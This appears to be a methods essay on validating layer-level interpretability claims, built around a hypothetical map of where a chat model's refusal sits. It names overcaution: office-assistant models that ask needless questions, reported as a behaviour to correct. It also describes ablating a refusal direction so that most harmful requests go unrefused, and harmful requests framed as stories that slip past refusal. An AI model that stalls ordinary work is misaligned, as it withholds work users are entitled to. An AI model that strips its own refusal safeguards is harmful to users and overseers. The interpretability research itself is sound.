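Choosing the best layer is a more serious problem, because no significance threshold fixes it. Suppose steering adds 60 refusals per 100 requests at all 32 layers, and each measured value varies around 60 with a standard deviation of about 4.9. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 values will be about 70 on average. The top layer then looks ten refusals better than a typical one, even though steering has the same effect at both. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another fixes this.

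Researchers can also mislead themselves by stopping a test when the results look favorable. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) points out that papers usually report a patching effect as a single number, even if the researcher monitored the results or adjusted the test along the way. Asiaee's method adds statistical guarantees that hold despite such monitoring. In tests on GPT-2 Small, the results also depended on which interventions were sampled, so a report should state how the researcher chose them.

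### One refusal map from start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how to use these precautions together. A 32-layer chat model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A researcher adds a refusal vector at one layer at a time and counts how many harmless requests the model newly refuses. Layer 14 produces the most new refusals, 71 per 100 requests, and the researcher writes in a first draft that refusal is located at layer 14.

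That sentence could mean that adding the vector at layer 14 triggers refusals, that refusal depends on the signal at layer 14, or that layer 14 itself produces the signal. The researcher decides to test all three, along with the implied claim that layer 14 is better than its neighbors.

Next the researcher writes down what will count as a result. The readouts are the number of clear refusals and the log-odds of refusing. A strength is usable only if benchmark accuracy falls by no more than 3 points and no more than 5% of answers are broken. It is safer to fix the readout before seeing which one looks better, because the choice can change the result. Khindkar and Povarova got quite different results for the same layer when they counted refusals and when they graded compliance. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared two very different readouts on a task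 about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both.

With the rules in place, the researcher measures a full response curve at every layer, in relative strength, on 100 harmless requests set aside for this purpose. Five of the 32 layers are enough to show the pattern:

| Layer | Threshold | Degradation strength | Most extra refusals below degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
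| 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 14 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 63 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 71 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 67 |
| 26 | Not reached | 0.15 | Undetermined |

Interventions also need to be compared over the same range of strengths. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) compared patching one site at a time with patching two together. At first, only the single-site patches went beyond the natural range of activations, and patching two sites seemed worse at detecting some kinds of relationship between the sites in 105 of 185 runs. When both methods used the same range of strengths, the number fell to 9.

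The researcher now fixes the strength for each layer and turns to 200 new harmless requests and 200 new harmful ones.

| Requests | Intervention | Refusals out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | 4 |
| Harmless | Refusal vector added at layer 14 | 128 |
| Harmless | Refusal vector added at layer 16 | 126 |
| Harmless | Vector for a curt tone added at layer 14 | 9 |
| Harmless | Random vector added at layer 14 | 6 |
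| Harmful | None | 190 |
| Harmful | Refusal direction removed at layer 14 | 76 |
| Harmful | Random direction removed at layer 14 | 189 |
| Harmful | Layer 14 stopped from writing along the direction | 184 |
| Harmful | Layers 10–13 stopped from writing along the direction | 98 |

The vector triggers refusals at layer 14 far more often than either control. But the effect has shrunk from 71 extra refusals per 100 to 62, and layer 16 now works just as well. If 40 requests came out differently at the two layers, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6 percentage points, so the researcher can't tell which layer is better. Trained edits weaken the case for layer 14 further. They worked at many random heads in Alpaca-7B, and when the researcher trains the best edit for each of five randomly chosen layers, three of those layers do as well as layer 14.

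Removing the direction at layer 14 eliminates most refusals, so the model depends on the signal there. *The Neuroscience Lens* warns that a bottleneck is necessary for every computation that passes through it but doesn't carry out any of them in particular. That warning applies here because layer 14 contributes almost nothing to the signal and layers 10 to 13 write much of it, as the last two rows of the table show.

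Stopping those four layers still leaves 98 refusals, so the researcher looks for a backup. Layers 20 to 23 also write a little along the direction. The test compares four conditions, using the average log-odds of refusal, Y:

| | Layers 20–23 intact | Layers 20–23 stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10–13 intact | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Layers 10–13 stopped | 0.5 | −2.5 |

If the two blocks contributed independently, the losses would add up. The interaction is

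T = Y(both stopped) − Y(first stopped) − Y(second stopped) + Y(neither stopped)

= −2.5 − 0.5 − 3.6 + 4.0 = −2.6.

Stopping both blocks costs 2.6 more than the separate losses predict, which is what a backup would produce.

Kadu and colleagues made the same four-way comparison on the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 Small, where Kevin Wang's team had found backup heads. They changed an earlier head and asked whether a later head's effect on the answer stayed the same. The effect typically stayed within 2.62% of its usual size, though the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. Because they held the later head's output fixed while changing the earlier one, the test could not detect any compensation by the later head. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the team had registered in advance. But the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those effects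 were too close to numerical noise, so the result remains exploratory under the team's own rules.

A model fitted only to single-site data predicted the joint effects with a typical error of 7.45 on the log-odds scale, while assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010. Fitting a curve to single-site data is a poor substitute for running the joint interventions, which takes little extra compute.

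The invented researcher then repeats the removal test on other data. On harmful requests from a different source, the refusal rate falls from 94% to 44%. On questions that the model refuses because it can't know the answer, the rate falls only from 90% to 86%. Combining the two kinds in one dataset would have obscured this difference. Rai and Geva (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that when a dataset mixes tasks that use different mechanisms, standard methods can merge them into one circuit that scores about as well as the separate ones. A good score on mixed data therefore doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. Low overlap between safety regions found with different datasets is another reason to repeat the test.

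In three other models, removal has the largest effect at 35%, 47% and 66% of the network's depth. The researcher drops any suggestion that layer 14, or 44% depth, has a general role.

The final step is to test a prediction that could fail. The model answers some harmful requests when they come as part of a story. If the story works by weakening the refusal signal before layer 14, restoring the signal there should bring the refusals back. The researcher predicts in advance that this will happen for more than half of 200 such requests. Refusals return for 124 of them, or 62% (95% interval 55% to 69%), compared with 5 when a random direction of the same size is used. A result of 20% would have suggested that most stories work in some other way, perhaps through later layers.

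Tests of mechanistic claims can be hard to pass. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud worked with small recurrent networks and set the pass marks before generating the test data, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed.

After validation, the claim in the invented case is that the model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a signal present at layer 14. Layers 10 to 13 write much of this signal, later layers partly compensate for its loss, and adding it at layer 14 or 16 triggers refusal. This revised claim is longer and more useful than the first draft. Based on the first map, a developer who wanted to protect refusal during further training would have frozen layer 14, which writes hardly any of the signal.

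### Where prompting acts

Researchers can also check a steering map against the activation changes that a prompt causes without any steering. For example, they can tell a model to be sycophantic and measure how its activations change at each layer.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this profile in two Llama models and a Qwen model, for sycophancy, evil and hallucination. For each layer, they compared the activations under the instruction with what that layer would have produced if it alone could not use the instruction. The difference is the layer's own contribution to the effect of prompting. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer used for steering was either the last one with a large contribution or the one after it.

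This is encouraging, but the nine cases amount to only about three independent comparisons, because the profiles were much the same for all three traits within a model. *Persona Vectors*, the 2025 study that supplied the steering layers, had not covered the smaller Llama model, and Heyman and Vandeputte set that layer themselves, so only two models have a layer from an outside source. The rule also counts either of two layers as a match. If good steering layers always fall in a band of about ten, a two-layer target would match by chance one time in five.

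Methods can agree on the layer but disagree on what happens there. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far steering was from reproducing prompting's changes, on a scale where doing nothing scores 1. Ordinary single-layer steering scored worse than doing nothing at the steered layer but improved to below 1 in later layers, apparently because the model redistributed the added change among the tokens. One likely reason for the poor match is that prompting changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while ordinary steering changes every token equally.

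### Training only the located layers

If a behavior depends on a few layers, training only those layers might change it with fewer side effects. *Human Interventions as Labels*, from October 2026, tested this in five model families. The models acted as office assistants and often asked needless questions, such as which draft to send when there was only one.

The team first used training examples to find the layer and steering strength that best turned a needless question into an action. They then trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, updating only a band of layers around the located site in one version and every layer in the other. To pass, a version had to cut needless questions sharply, keep nearly all the legitimate ones, and lose little general ability. The team repeated the whole process three times for every model except Gemma.

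| Model | Depth of located site | Decisions changed, strong push | Decisions changed, milder push | Band only: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

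Steering worked at some layer in every model family, but training that part of the network was reliably the better choice only in Qwen. So a map that passes a steering test can still be a poor guide to which part of the network to train.

The steering evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks in the third column. Random directions changed no decisions at these sites, but the team tested them only with the milder procedure, so the fair comparison is with the fourth column. In Gemma, a more meaningful control, a direction for the style of asking questions, changed all 76 decisions, while the located direction changed 9 at the same dose. This is why the invented researcher tried a vector for a curt tone as well as a random one.

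However, the map may still be right if band-only training fails. In Gemma, a band of 3 layers was too narrow for the model to learn the corrections. With bands of 8 to 12 layers, the model learned them too crudely and stopped asking any questions, even necessary ones. With a band of 18 of the 26 layers, it learned to tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones. The narrower bands may have contained the right layers but too little capacity. The main comparison also changed the number of trained layers along with their position, so an equally wide band elsewhere in the network would be a better control.

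The team tried to predict which models would suit band-only training. Their first rule was based on how distinct the located direction was from the style direction, and the result on OLMo-3 refuted it. The second was based on the depth of the site. The two rules gave opposite predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong. The team had written the predictions in their notes beforehand, so they couldn't reinterpret the results. They stopped instead of fitting a third rule to the same five models.

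Training may also change the mechanism that the map describes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that static maps were a worse guide for further training than a method aimed at the model's future mechanism.

### Models with a known mechanism

None of these checks gives a map's error rate, because nobody knows the true location of refusal in an ordinary chat model. Researchers can measure error rates on models they build with a known mechanism.

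*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a task through a specified circuit, so methods for finding circuits can be compared directly. ACDC, a widely used method, identified the true circuits much better than Subnetwork Probing, but was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection.

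The paper describes the benchmark as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that fails on these models won't work on a frontier model. But a method that succeeds on them could still fail on a frontier model, because a circuit trained into a small model may be much tidier than one that emerges on its own, with fewer backups and less overlap with other functions.

Experiments that plant knowledge in larger models, such as those by Qian's and Boglioni's teams, are closer to the real problem. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks for memorized text. In one, the correct location is known, and the other tests what happens when researchers delete the neurons a method picks out. The deletions often damaged other memorized passages too, so finding the right neurons did not guarantee that deleting them would affect only the target passage.

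Standard tests for localization are still new. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, says that the field lacks unified benchmarks and evaluation protocols. The closest thing to a standard test may be the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the basis for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and that the best gains came from combining methods and from regularization, which discourages a method from fitting noise.

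For depth maps, the most informative benchmark would be a set of chat models with planted refusal mechanisms. In some, one layer would write the signal and another would read it. In others, the mechanism would be spread over ten layers, or a second route would take over when the first failed. A research team that didn't know which model was which could run the full procedure on each. The share of the layers it named that were wrong would be a direct estimate of how often such claims are false, at least for mechanisms of those kinds.
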